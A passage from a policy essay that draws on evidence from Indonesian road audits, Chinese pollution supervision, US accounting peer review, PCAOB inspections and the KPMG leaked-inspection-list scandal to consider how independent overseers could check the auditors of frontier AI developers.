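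Olken compared the auditors' ratings with his engineers' estimates and found less money missing in villages with better ratings for administrative paperwork. The auditors' ratings of the road itself showed no such relationship. The paperwork result is some reassurance about the agency, which people often considered corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Olken warned that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors if the same ones kept returning.

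### Central supervision in China

In China, local governments enforce national pollution rules and may protect local industry from them. The central government watches some firms directly through its National Specially Monitored Firms programme. *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?* (Zhang, Chen and Guo, 2018) estimated the programme's effect with a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just inside the programme's cut-off with similar firms just outside it. Central supervision reduced firms' emissions of chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, by at least 26.8%.

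This resembles second-level oversight of AI auditors more closely than the Indonesian audits do, because the central government was supervising other enforcers. The measurement is weaker, however, because Zhang and colleagues relied on China's environmental statistics instead of sending engineers to take samples. According to Xuehua Zhang's *Implementation of Pollution Control Targets in China* (2017), the central government set up a programme in 2007 to verify locally reported pollution because it believed that falsification was widespread. Some of the 26.8% could therefore reflect a change in reporting.

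*Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* attributes lower pollution after recentralisation to less local protectionism, not to more money or staff for enforcement. This favours an overseer without ties to the auditors over one that only adds inspectors. However, *Central–Local Relations*, which introduces a collection of studies on China, reports that stronger central links made information harder to fabricate but did not always improve environmental governance.

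### Where misconduct moved

The Indonesian auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of all households had such work. Audits did not clearly increase jobs for other well-connected villagers, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Both findings make it less likely that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken considers the pattern suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with nepotism. Nepotism still costs the village less than theft, because the relatives do work for their wages.

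A study of water regulation in China, summarised in the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, found that local officials enforced the rules more heavily on firms that the central government tracked, while other firms continued to pollute. If neglect by officials also made firms just outside the Specially Monitored programme dirtier, the 26.8% would overstate the programme's net benefit.

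People can also postpone misconduct until the inspectors leave. In 2016 China began central environmental inspections whose results count in local officials' assessments. *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System* (Zhou, Feng and Chen, 2021) describes how local governments acted drastically during the month of inspection and air quality improved temporarily.

The Gujarat experiment shows less sign of displacement. Factories under the new system could have avoided honest auditors by submitting no report, but they submitted about as often as other factories. They knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have run their filters harder on those days, yet pollution was lower months after the last visit. But the published results cover only eight pollutants, so they would not reveal a shift to other pollutants.

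Official checks may also discourage unofficial ones. Olken invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, but this had little average effect on missing money. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that villagers' participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in audited villages. If AI auditing works the same way, an overseer could lead journalists and outside researchers to do less checking of their own.

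### What carries over to AI audits

How honestly the Gujarat audit firms reported depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The same should be true of AI auditors, which is a reason not to rely on a firm's good name or its record with another client. AI oversight can also keep auditors and re-checkers separate, if the overseer's staff do not sell audits to the same developers. Random assignment needs some adjustment, because auditors would need time to learn an AI developer's affairs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

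Gujarat's auditors also had better access, because a factory that refused to submit an audit risked closure. Raji and colleagues found that, unlike outside oversight of AI products, every audit system they surveyed in other fields had some way to obtain confidential information.

The largest difference is that the engineers in Gujarat had a cheap, objective measurement. They could return ten days later, sample the same pipe with the same method and compare both readings with the legal limit. The entire audit cost about $900, while Brundage and colleagues put even the shallowest AI audit at $300,000 or more. There is no agreed unit, limit or instrument for testing a claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon. The developer might also change the model or its filters within ten days, so a fair repeat would require a saved copy of the whole system.

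An AI overseer would also need an estimate of how much two honest audits normally differ. Olken used test roads to measure how much gravel goes missing when nobody steals any. Without a similar baseline, an overseer that reaches a different conclusion from the auditor cannot distinguish leniency from ordinary disagreement.

The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. The researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of factories and thousands of readings, so they could rank auditors by accuracy and pay them accordingly. If AI auditors completed 20 frontier audits in a year and the overseer repeated one in five, it would have four comparisons, too few to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one.

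For these reasons, the Indonesian audits may be a better guide to what an AI overseer would find. It would often discover missing records and skipped steps but be unable to prove that anyone had hidden a danger. Olken's results suggest that such findings can still show where to investigate further, and that even imperfect audits deter some misconduct when their results become public.

Displacement could be a greater problem in AI because so much is hard to measure. Raji and colleagues cite criticism that Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue concentrated on fairness, which is easier to measure, and drew attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. An overseer that re-checks only standard test scores could also push auditors towards what is easy to measure. If it always re-checked the best-known public model, developers and auditors could take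 less care with internal ones. Choosing models at random and without notice would reduce that risk, but only if the overseer had a complete list of the developer's models.

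## What financial auditing shows: peer review and PCAOB inspection

The United States has used two forms of second-level oversight for financial auditors. For nearly 25 years, audit firms reviewed each other. Since 2004, PCAOB inspectors have examined the audits of listed companies instead. Both systems have produced public reports on hundreds of audit firms. Researchers have used these reports to study whether oversight improved audits and whether it helped companies tell good auditors from bad ones.

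### How audit firms reviewed each other

After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating auditors, and the profession responded by regulating itself. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, came to require a peer review every three years for firms that audited listed companies. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. A single audit firm conducted 914 of them, and the firm under review could choose its reviewer. Teams appointed by the AICPA or drawn from associations of audit firms conducted the rest.

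Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. They focused on the firm's quality control, such as its rules on independence, training and accepting risky clients, and on whether staff followed those rules. The firm then received a single public opinion. It was "clean" if the reviewer found no significant weaknesses, "unmodified" with weaknesses if they were significant but not serious, "modified" if they were serious, and "adverse" if they were very serious.

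More than half of the 1,001 firms had at least one significant weakness, but reviewers gave only 41 a modified or adverse opinion. In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) lists this episode among the causes of the later reform.

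The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion. Hilary and Lennox found no breach of the ban, but a firm could still replace a reviewer it disliked. Lennox and Pittman followed 907 cases in which a firm had two consecutive reviews. Of the 26 firms whose first review was modified or adverse, 18 (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 32% of the others. Lennox and Pittman also found evidence, though weaker, that firms got better opinions through these choices than they would otherwise have received.

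Many firms that dropped a reviewer were probably shopping for a milder opinion, not replacing someone they considered incompetent. Hilary and Lennox read the letters that reviewed firms sent to the AICPA and found none that disputed the review. Acemoglu's auditor goes easy on a client to keep the engagement, and peer reviewers had the same reason to go easy on the auditors they were meant to oversee.

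Reviewers were also harsher on their competitors. Firms received worse opinions when the reviewer was based within 50 miles or when both were national firms. Hilary and Lennox took this as a sign that reviewers from further away disclosed fewer problems, although a competitor may also have exaggerated faults to win clients. Teams appointed by the AICPA were stricter too, which supports their interpretation, but there were only 14 of these teams.

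### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

After Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 ended self-regulation for auditors of listed companies. Listed companies now fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Inspectors may have worked for audit firms but cannot do so while they inspect. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

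*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) describes how the PCAOB inspects audit firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB picks some audits at random and others by risk, for example because the audited company is large or does much of its business in emerging markets. The audit firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors then read the working papers and interview the audit team.

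If the inspectors suspect a deficiency, the firm can respond. Problems it does not resolve appear in Part I of the public report as deficiency findings, which mean that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The report does not name the audited company. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control confidential for 12 months and publishes them, as Part II findings, only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. For serious violations, the PCAOB can also censure a firm, fine it or limit the audits it may do.

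Most PCAOB inspections are small. Among the 545 inspection reports that Lennox and Pittman collected for 2005 to 2007, the typical visit lasted four days at firms with fewer than 100 listed clients and five months at larger firms. Firms with between 11 and 99 clients had 27 on average, and inspectors reviewed about six of those audits. If they inspected a firm every three years, they would review a given company's audit about once every 14 years on average. A rate this low can deter misconduct only if a bad finding seriously harms the firm, or if firms believe that inspectors can tell which audits to check.

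Fines may not be enough. In a letter to the PCAOB, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sheldon Whitehouse pointed to a $2 million penalty on the audit firm BDO, whose global network had revenue of $14 billion that year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). The US firm that paid the fine earned only part of that revenue, but the fine was still small. Losing clients can cost much more. According to Liu and Matsuno, Boone and colleagues found in 2015 that Deloitte kept fewer clients and raised its fees more slowly after the PCAOB disciplined it in 2007.

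### What companies could learn from the reports

If companies learn something useful about an auditor from a review, audit firms with good reviews should gain clients and those with bad ones should lose them. Hilary and Lennox tested this for peer review, and Lennox and Pittman repeated the test for PCAOB inspections. Both studies counted the listed companies each audit firm gained or lost in the 12 months after its report.

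| Report on the audit firm | Number of reports | Firm gained clients overall | Firm lost clients overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: clean | 453 | 13% | 6% |
| Peer review: unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | 14% | 14% |
| Peer review: modified or adverse | 41 | 5% | 29% |
| PCAOB: no findings | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB: one finding | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB: several findings | 149 | 32% | 34% |

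An audit firm's number of clients rose by 3.5% on average after a clean peer review and fell by 6.8% after a modified or adverse one. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinion and client changes in the year before the review, which suggests that companies were not already leaving the bad firms. Companies also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but showed no clear reaction to those they could have noticed.

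A company that wanted a lenient auditor would have had reason to move to a badly reviewed firm but, judging by this result, more companies moved to well-reviewed ones. Listed companies have a reason to do so, because investors and lenders offer better terms to a company with a reputable auditor. An AI developer would have the same reason only if its customers, insurers or investors cared who had audited it.

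Lennox and Pittman found no reliable link between PCAOB findings about an audit firm and whether it later gained or lost clients. Firms with several findings look different in the table mostly because they are larger. Inspectors list every deficient audit they find and examine more audits at larger firms, so firms with at least 100 clients averaged 10.5 findings, compared with 0.5 for firms with a single client. Large firms are also more likely to gain or lose a client in any given year. But most estimates were in the expected direction, and the simple comparison between firms with no findings and those with several fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a small reaction by clients may have gone undetected.

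Lennox and Pittman concluded that the parts of a peer review that mattered to companies were mainly the overall grade and the weaknesses in quality control. PCAOB reports contain no overall grade, and they leave out quality control weaknesses unless the firm has failed to fix them. The public therefore learned less about which firms were good from the PCAOB than from peer review, even though the PCAOB was more independent. This would also explain why Deloitte's clients reacted to a disciplinary order, which is a clear verdict on the firm.

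Confidentiality gives a firm an incentive to fix a problem, because a problem fixed within 12 months stays out of public view. Congress wrote this rule into the Act. Hilary and Lennox would prefer immediate disclosure, since clients can punish a weak firm only if they know about the weakness.

Other evidence also suggests that peer reviews were informative. The PCAOB seems to have used them to choose which firms to inspect first. Of the previously reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12% had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with none of those it inspected in 2006 or 2007. Inspectors also reported more deficiencies at firms that peer reviewers had criticised. Hilary and Lennox found that firms with clean reviews were less likely to have clients that the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts.

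Other comparisons favour inspection. Lennox and Pittman cite work by Gunny and Zhang, who found that companies reported lower-quality earnings when PCAOB inspectors had disclosed breaches of accounting rules at their audit firm. Peer reviews showed no such relationship. Gao and colleagues model the change from peer review to PCAOB inspection as a move from informed judgement to committed inspection, and they describe the evidence on which works better as mixed.

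### Weak auditors left the market

Inspection can raise average audit quality if the worst firms leave, even if no firm changes how it works. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The firms that left were worse than those that stayed. They had more often avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and had received harsher reports.

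Their former clients then became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox interpret this as better auditing by the new firms. A new firm may also give more warnings because it is unfamiliar with the company and wants to protect itself. A warning is useful only if the company is in danger.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, date the departures to between 2002 and 2004. The inspections in Lennox and Pittman's data began only in May 2004, so many of these firms probably left because they expected an inspection rather than because they had failed one. The prospect of inspection may therefore have had as much effect as the inspections. But the Act also changed other rules, including those on companies' internal controls, and a small firm could have decided that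 the new paperwork cost more than a few listed clients were worth.

Losing 600 weak firms did little harm in a market with many others. But only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model, so losing even two or three could leave developers with hardly any choice and the remaining auditors with more work than they can do well.

### What inspected auditors did differently

The clearest evidence on auditors who stayed comes from audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to guard against error and fraud in its accounts. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared changes within the same audit firms over time, which removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of trends that affected all of them. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal control audits, the firm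 later gave more companies an adverse opinion on their controls.

In the working-paper version, DeFond and Lennox (2015) report that the additional adverse opinions went to companies whose controls warranted them, which suggests that the criticized firms did not simply become harsher with everybody. Audit fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work. However, inspectors do not issue findings at random, and a firm may improve after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

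Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States, and their auditors fall under the PCAOB's rules, but some governments have kept its inspectors out. Researchers can therefore compare foreign auditors who could expect an inspection with those who could not. Because both groups worked under the same American rules, the comparison helps separate the effect of inspection from that of the Act's other rules. Lamoreaux made this comparison in 2016, and Liu and Matsuno list his study among three which found that inspections improved foreign auditors' work and brought them more business. However, countries that refuse foreign inspectors may also differ from others in how strictly they police companies and auditors themselves.

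Another test is whether an unexpected rise or fall in reported profit moves a company's share price more, as it should if investors trust audited accounts more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how investors respond to earnings under the inspection regime. Gao and colleagues cite the 2020 published version as evidence that PCAOB inspections can make company reports more credible. But investors might trust an inspected auditor more even if the quality of its work had stayed the same.

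Aobdia studied in 2018 what happens after inspectors examine a particular audit. According to Liu and Matsuno, he found that both audit firms and their clients respond, often by moving towards the standard that the Part I findings imply. After criticism of their quality control, firms took steps to improve the companies' financial reports. This suggests that auditors treat a finding as information about what the overseer wants, as well as a punishment, which is helpful if the overseer wants the right things.

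Improvement can also spread beyond the office at fault. Liu and Matsuno cite a 2022 study of PCAOB enforcement cases by Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang. Offices of large audit firms did better audits after the PCAOB punished another office of the same firm, while offices of small firms responded when it punished a local competitor. An overseer can therefore influence more audits than it examines, as long as other auditors hear about the punishment.

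Auditors also learn which of their audits an inspector is likely to pick. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines how audit teams respond to their own firm's inspections. These inspections are often predictable, and teams concentrate their effort on the audits that are later selected. Effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team works harder on the same client in later years. The client's financial reports then improve, unless the PCAOB has found the firm's inspection programme deficient. These findings, and KPMG's use of leaked PCAOB inspection plans, show the value of keeping selections secret.

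### Harsher inspection after a bad record

The PCAOB watches firms with recent deficiency findings more closely. In a model proposed by Liu and Matsuno, this gives auditors an added incentive to work carefully. Careful work makes a finding less likely this year, and a clean record then means lighter inspection next year. They call this later benefit dynamic deterrence and plan to measure it with data on audit hours and inspection results, but so far they have only simulated it.

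In the paper's two-period example, careful work lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.5 and a finding lowers it by 2. Careful work cuts the chance of a deficiency from 60% to 20%. Under a flat policy, inspectors detect and report 27% of deficiencies, whatever the auditor's record. Under the alternative, they detect and report 23% if the auditor's record is clean and 90% after a finding. With a clean record, a careless auditor therefore has a 14% chance of a finding (0.23 × 0.6) and a careful one about a 5% chance. A finding makes inspectors nearly four times as likely to detect and report any deficiency in the next period.

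Auditors also have unpredictable costs in the model, so they are careful only some of the time. In the first period, they are careful 42.9% of the time under the flat policy and 43.3% under the policy based on past findings, even though inspectors look less hard under that policy. Without the threat of later scrutiny, the lower rate of 23% would have made them careful only 42.2% of the time. Over both periods, the policy based on past findings uses 3% less monitoring and results in about 4% fewer reported deficiencies.

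These gains are small, and they come from parameters that Liu and Matsuno chose for illustration. The model predicts that auditors relax after a clean result, much like the teams that eased off after a good internal rating. In the second period they are careful 42% of the time with a clean record and 55% after a finding. An overseer that relied on AI auditors' past records would need to keep a fairly high minimum rate of checks, because one careless audit by a trusted firm could do great harm. The model also assumes that the auditor expects to be in business next year and cares about it, which may not be true of a small organisation that is close to running out of money.

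### Deficiency findings and restatements

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022 and 46% in 2023, according to the senators' letter. The 2023 average at the four largest firms was 26%. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. A finding also means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, and the opinion may still have been right. The senators' claim that investors face a "coin flip" when they decide whether to trust an audit therefore goes too far.

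The audit profession makes a stronger version of this objection. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement by the auditors' trade body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The argument is that if nearly all the accounts were correct, inspectors are mostly finding gaps in the auditors' files. Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, complained in 2024 that the results lumped all deficiencies together regardless of severity. The senators replied that the PCAOB sorts deficiencies into three categories and that the 46% covered only the most serious one.

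The trade body is right that the two numbers measure different things, and an overseer that reported only a deficiency rate would give the public a poor idea of the harm done. But restatements undercount audit failures. Inspectors read the auditor's files and do not audit the company again. If the auditor never tested whether a warehouse held the stock the company claimed, the file cannot show whether the stock was there. Somebody has to do the missing work, usually the auditor who skipped it. A restatement would embarrass both the company and the auditor, so neither is eager to find a reason for one. A fraud may also take years to emerge, while the figure for 2025 was available by August 2026.

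Audits of very different quality can also result in a low number of restatements. Suppose that 5% of the 312 companies, about 16, had seriously misstated their accounts, and that one in five of the misstatements auditors miss is later discovered. Auditors would miss about three misstatements if they catch 80% of them, and about nine if they catch 40%. The chance of seeing exactly one restatement is about 33% in the first case and 29% in the second, so the single restatement of 2025 does little to distinguish careful auditors from careless ones.

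The number used to be higher. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Hermanson and colleagues of 316 early reports on small audit firms, of which 22 (7%) disclosed that the inspection had led to a restatement. Inspectors looked at about three audits per small firm in those years, so the rate per audit was probably between 2% and 3%, several times the rate for 2025. The early inspections covered small firms and went first to those with bad peer reviews, which would account for at least part of the difference.

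The deficiency rate is more relevant to an overseer because it measures whether auditors did enough work to justify their opinions. If an auditor skips the tests, the public can't rely on its opinion, even if the client happens to be honest. The same is true of an AI auditor that certifies a safe model without testing it properly. Waiting for the equivalent of a restatement, such as an accident or a developer's admission that its safety claim was false, would be a slow and dangerous way to discover inadequate audits.

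### Audit quality and collusion

Almost all of these studies measure audit quality, and measure collusion only indirectly. Auditors who issue more adverse opinions after an inspection may be finding more problems or reporting problems they used to keep quiet about. The 600 firms that left the market may have been incompetent, compromised or too small.

Collusion could even lower the number of inspection findings. An auditor who has agreed to hide a problem has a reason to keep a file that looks complete, recording every expected test but omitting the result that would reveal the problem. The inspectors' method is better suited to catching an auditor who did too little work than one who did the work and hid the result.

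The closest thing to evidence of a bargain between audit firms and their peer reviewers is that firms dropped reviewers who had criticised them, and reviewers could foresee this. Nobody has shown that a reviewer softened an opinion in return for being kept on. PCAOB inspection removes the temptation to do so, because the audit firm cannot choose its inspector. Auditors still face the same temptation when they audit a company, because the company chooses and pays them.

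Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at which clients received the additional adverse opinions. If inspection mainly reduces carelessness, adverse opinions should become more common among large and small clients alike. If it also deters leniency towards valuable clients, the increase should be largest among the clients whose loss would hurt the auditor most.

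## When the overseer itself is captured

An overseer can inspect auditors every year without disciplining them. Its staff may leak confidential information to the auditors, politicians may press it to do less, or it may depend on the auditors for staff, money and expertise. The PCAOB has had one proven case of leaking. It has also been under strong political pressure since 2025, and observers disagree about whether this has made its inspections more lenient.

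### How KPMG obtained the inspection plans

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts the firm admitted, describes what KPMG's senior staff did next.

KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect the firm for the PCAOB. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year. He testified that David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner responsible for audit quality, told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Sweet gave the list to Middendorf's deputy, Thomas Whittle. By then KPMG had locked the files for nearly all the listed audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone had changed them. But Sweet told some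 auditors why the PCAOB had chosen their work, which helped them prepare their answers. He also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict future inspections.

Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, sent Sweet confidential material before she joined him at KPMG that summer. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, an inspection leader still at the PCAOB, phoned Holder soon after missing a promotion and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients on the new list. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies but still had time to assemble the final files. Senior staff reviewed the files of seven banks and suggested changes, telling the auditors the review was routine.

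That year, inspectors did not criticize KPMG's audits of banks' general reserves for bad loans, which they had often criticized before. Whittle worried that a relapse would be hard to explain if the leaks stopped. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks instead of those on the leaked list and found deficient work on loan reserves in six. Ten audits are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that KPMG's inspection results had improved much more than the quality of its audits.

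In January 2017 Wada gave Holder his CV and a preliminary list of audits to be inspected in the coming year. In February he gave her the full list of 47. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* that he called it the "grocery list". These audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed the work as well as the paperwork. But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, the partner suspected a leak and reported it. KPMG then told the PCAOB.

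### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 for illicit use of PCAOB data. The settlement also covered auditors who had cheated on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

Prosecutors won convictions against six people. A jury found Middendorf and Wada guilty of wire fraud in March 2019 but acquitted them of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both remained free on bail while they appealed.

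Their convictions were overturned on a point of law. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled in a different case that a health agency's confidential plans for new rules were not property. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded in *Motion Information Statement*, a filing to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, that the PCAOB's lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December, as King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports. The other four defendants' convictions were then vacated on similar grounds, ending with Holder's on 8 March 2024.

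The outcome does not cast doubt on the facts KPMG admitted. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that all six remained barred from appearing before the SEC and that most lost or surrendered their accounting licences. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an ethics tip line. But the case exposed a gap in the law. A legislature creating an overseer for AI auditors could avoid that gap by making it an offence in itself to leak or use inspection plans, so that prosecutors would not have to prove the plans were property.

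### Why the selection has to be secret

Suppose an audit firm carries out 500 audits, 200 of them deficient, and the overseer picks 50 at random to inspect. The overseer should find about 20 deficient audits, or 40%. If the firm obtains the list of selected audits and repairs those 20 before the inspection, the overseer finds none, even though 180 of the 500 audits, or 36%, are still deficient.

Keeping the inspection list secret also affects the audits that nobody inspects. If a deficiency finding costs an auditor 100 and each audit has a 10% chance of inspection, the auditor would spend up to 10 on every audit to avoid one. An auditor with the list would spend up to 100 on each selected audit and nothing on the others. If auditors had the list, the overseer could double its inspections and still have no effect on the audits it did not inspect.

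### Political pressure on the PCAOB

The PCAOB depends on Congress for its existence and on the SEC for its board and budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*.

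In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the PCAOB, leaving only George Botic from the previous board. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young (EY), which the PCAOB inspects, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that board members have been replaced after a change of administration before.

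The PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). It also cut the chairman's pay by 52% and other members' by 42% (Jenkins, 2026). One board member argued for deeper cuts to the inspection staff (PCAOB, *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*). The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

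These cuts leave most of the inspectors in place, so a planned change in what they examine may matter more. Logothetis wants them to look less at individual audit files and more at firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's (2026) *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

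Many audit firms support the new approach to inspections. One of them, RSM, told the PCAOB that inspectors should ask whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas, not whether they followed "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Better quality control could also improve audits that inspectors never open. But KPMG's leak scheme is a reason for caution, because the people who ran it worked in the office responsible for the firm's quality control.

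Political pressure on the PCAOB does not prove that audit firms have captured it, because an elected government may want lighter regulation for its own reasons. In that case the PCAOB is obeying its superiors rather than the firms, but auditors will still take less care if they expect fewer findings and milder punishment.

The SEC may take over some of the punishment. It is setting up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. But its chief enforcement accountant expects the group to look for fundamental failures, such as an audit without the required independent reviewer, rather than second-guess auditors' judgement. The SEC's overall enforcement has also declined, to 348 actions in the 2026 fiscal year, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity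 plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026).

### Better audits or a softer overseer

The companies audited by the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. In both 2022 and 2023, PCAOB inspectors reported deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at these firms. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and to 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for each of the six firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

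| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain the latest fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. He puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' fall from 20% to 8% at one in 14,000. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but none explaining the much larger one in 2025.

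Kramer also found the dates of the reports odd. In 2025 all four reports bore the same date, but in 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report, and the board can then remove findings. Kramer suspects that the board did remove some, although he thinks the SEC may have intervened instead. He acknowledges that this is "one speculation on top of another", but he thinks it is even more speculative to attribute the entire fall to better audits at all four firms at once.

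The strongest evidence that audits improved is that serious flaws began to decline before the new board arrived. *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that on 25 September 2025 Botic, then acting chairman, said preliminary results already showed fewer serious flaws than in 2024. The new board could not have influenced those results. But the House had already voted to abolish the PCAOB by then, and inspectors could have become more cautious without being told to.

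The audit industry attributes the decline to better audits. EY calls its 5% rate a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality sees the decline as meaningful progress. Both have an interest in this explanation, but large investments could well have improved audits.

Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits by BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped reporting problems. But the deficiency rate fell by 60% at the four largest firms, compared with 43% at BDO and 31% at Grant Thornton. The overseer may have been gentler with the most powerful firms, or those firms may have had more money to spend on improvement.

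The rate may also have fallen partly because the inspectors chose different audits. They select most audits based on risk, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG, so picking less risky audits in 2025 would have lowered the rate even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed. Comparing only the randomly selected audits from each year would remove most of this problem.

The draft reports would show whether the board or the SEC removed findings. The law keeps them confidential, but audit firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. Kramer urges these committees to ask what changed between the draft and final reports, and why. He also suggests that Congress investigate who voted for any changes and whether former EY staff stayed out of decisions about EY. Such an investigation has become more likely because the Democrats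 take control of Congress in 2027.

If the drafts matched the final reports, inspectors could still have become more lenient when they examined the files. Someone outside the PCAOB could test this by re-inspecting a sample of the audits that passed, using the standards of 2024. In 2025 the PCAOB examined 256 audits at the four firms and reported 20 as deficient. If the true deficiency rate was still 20%, another 31 deficient audits would be among the 236 that passed, and a random sample of 60 should contain about eight. If audits had really improved, the sample should contain few or none beyond the cases where honest inspectors would disagree anyway. The test needs to happen before memories fade and the inspection method changes, because new results may not be comparable with old ones.

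### Staff, fees and expertise

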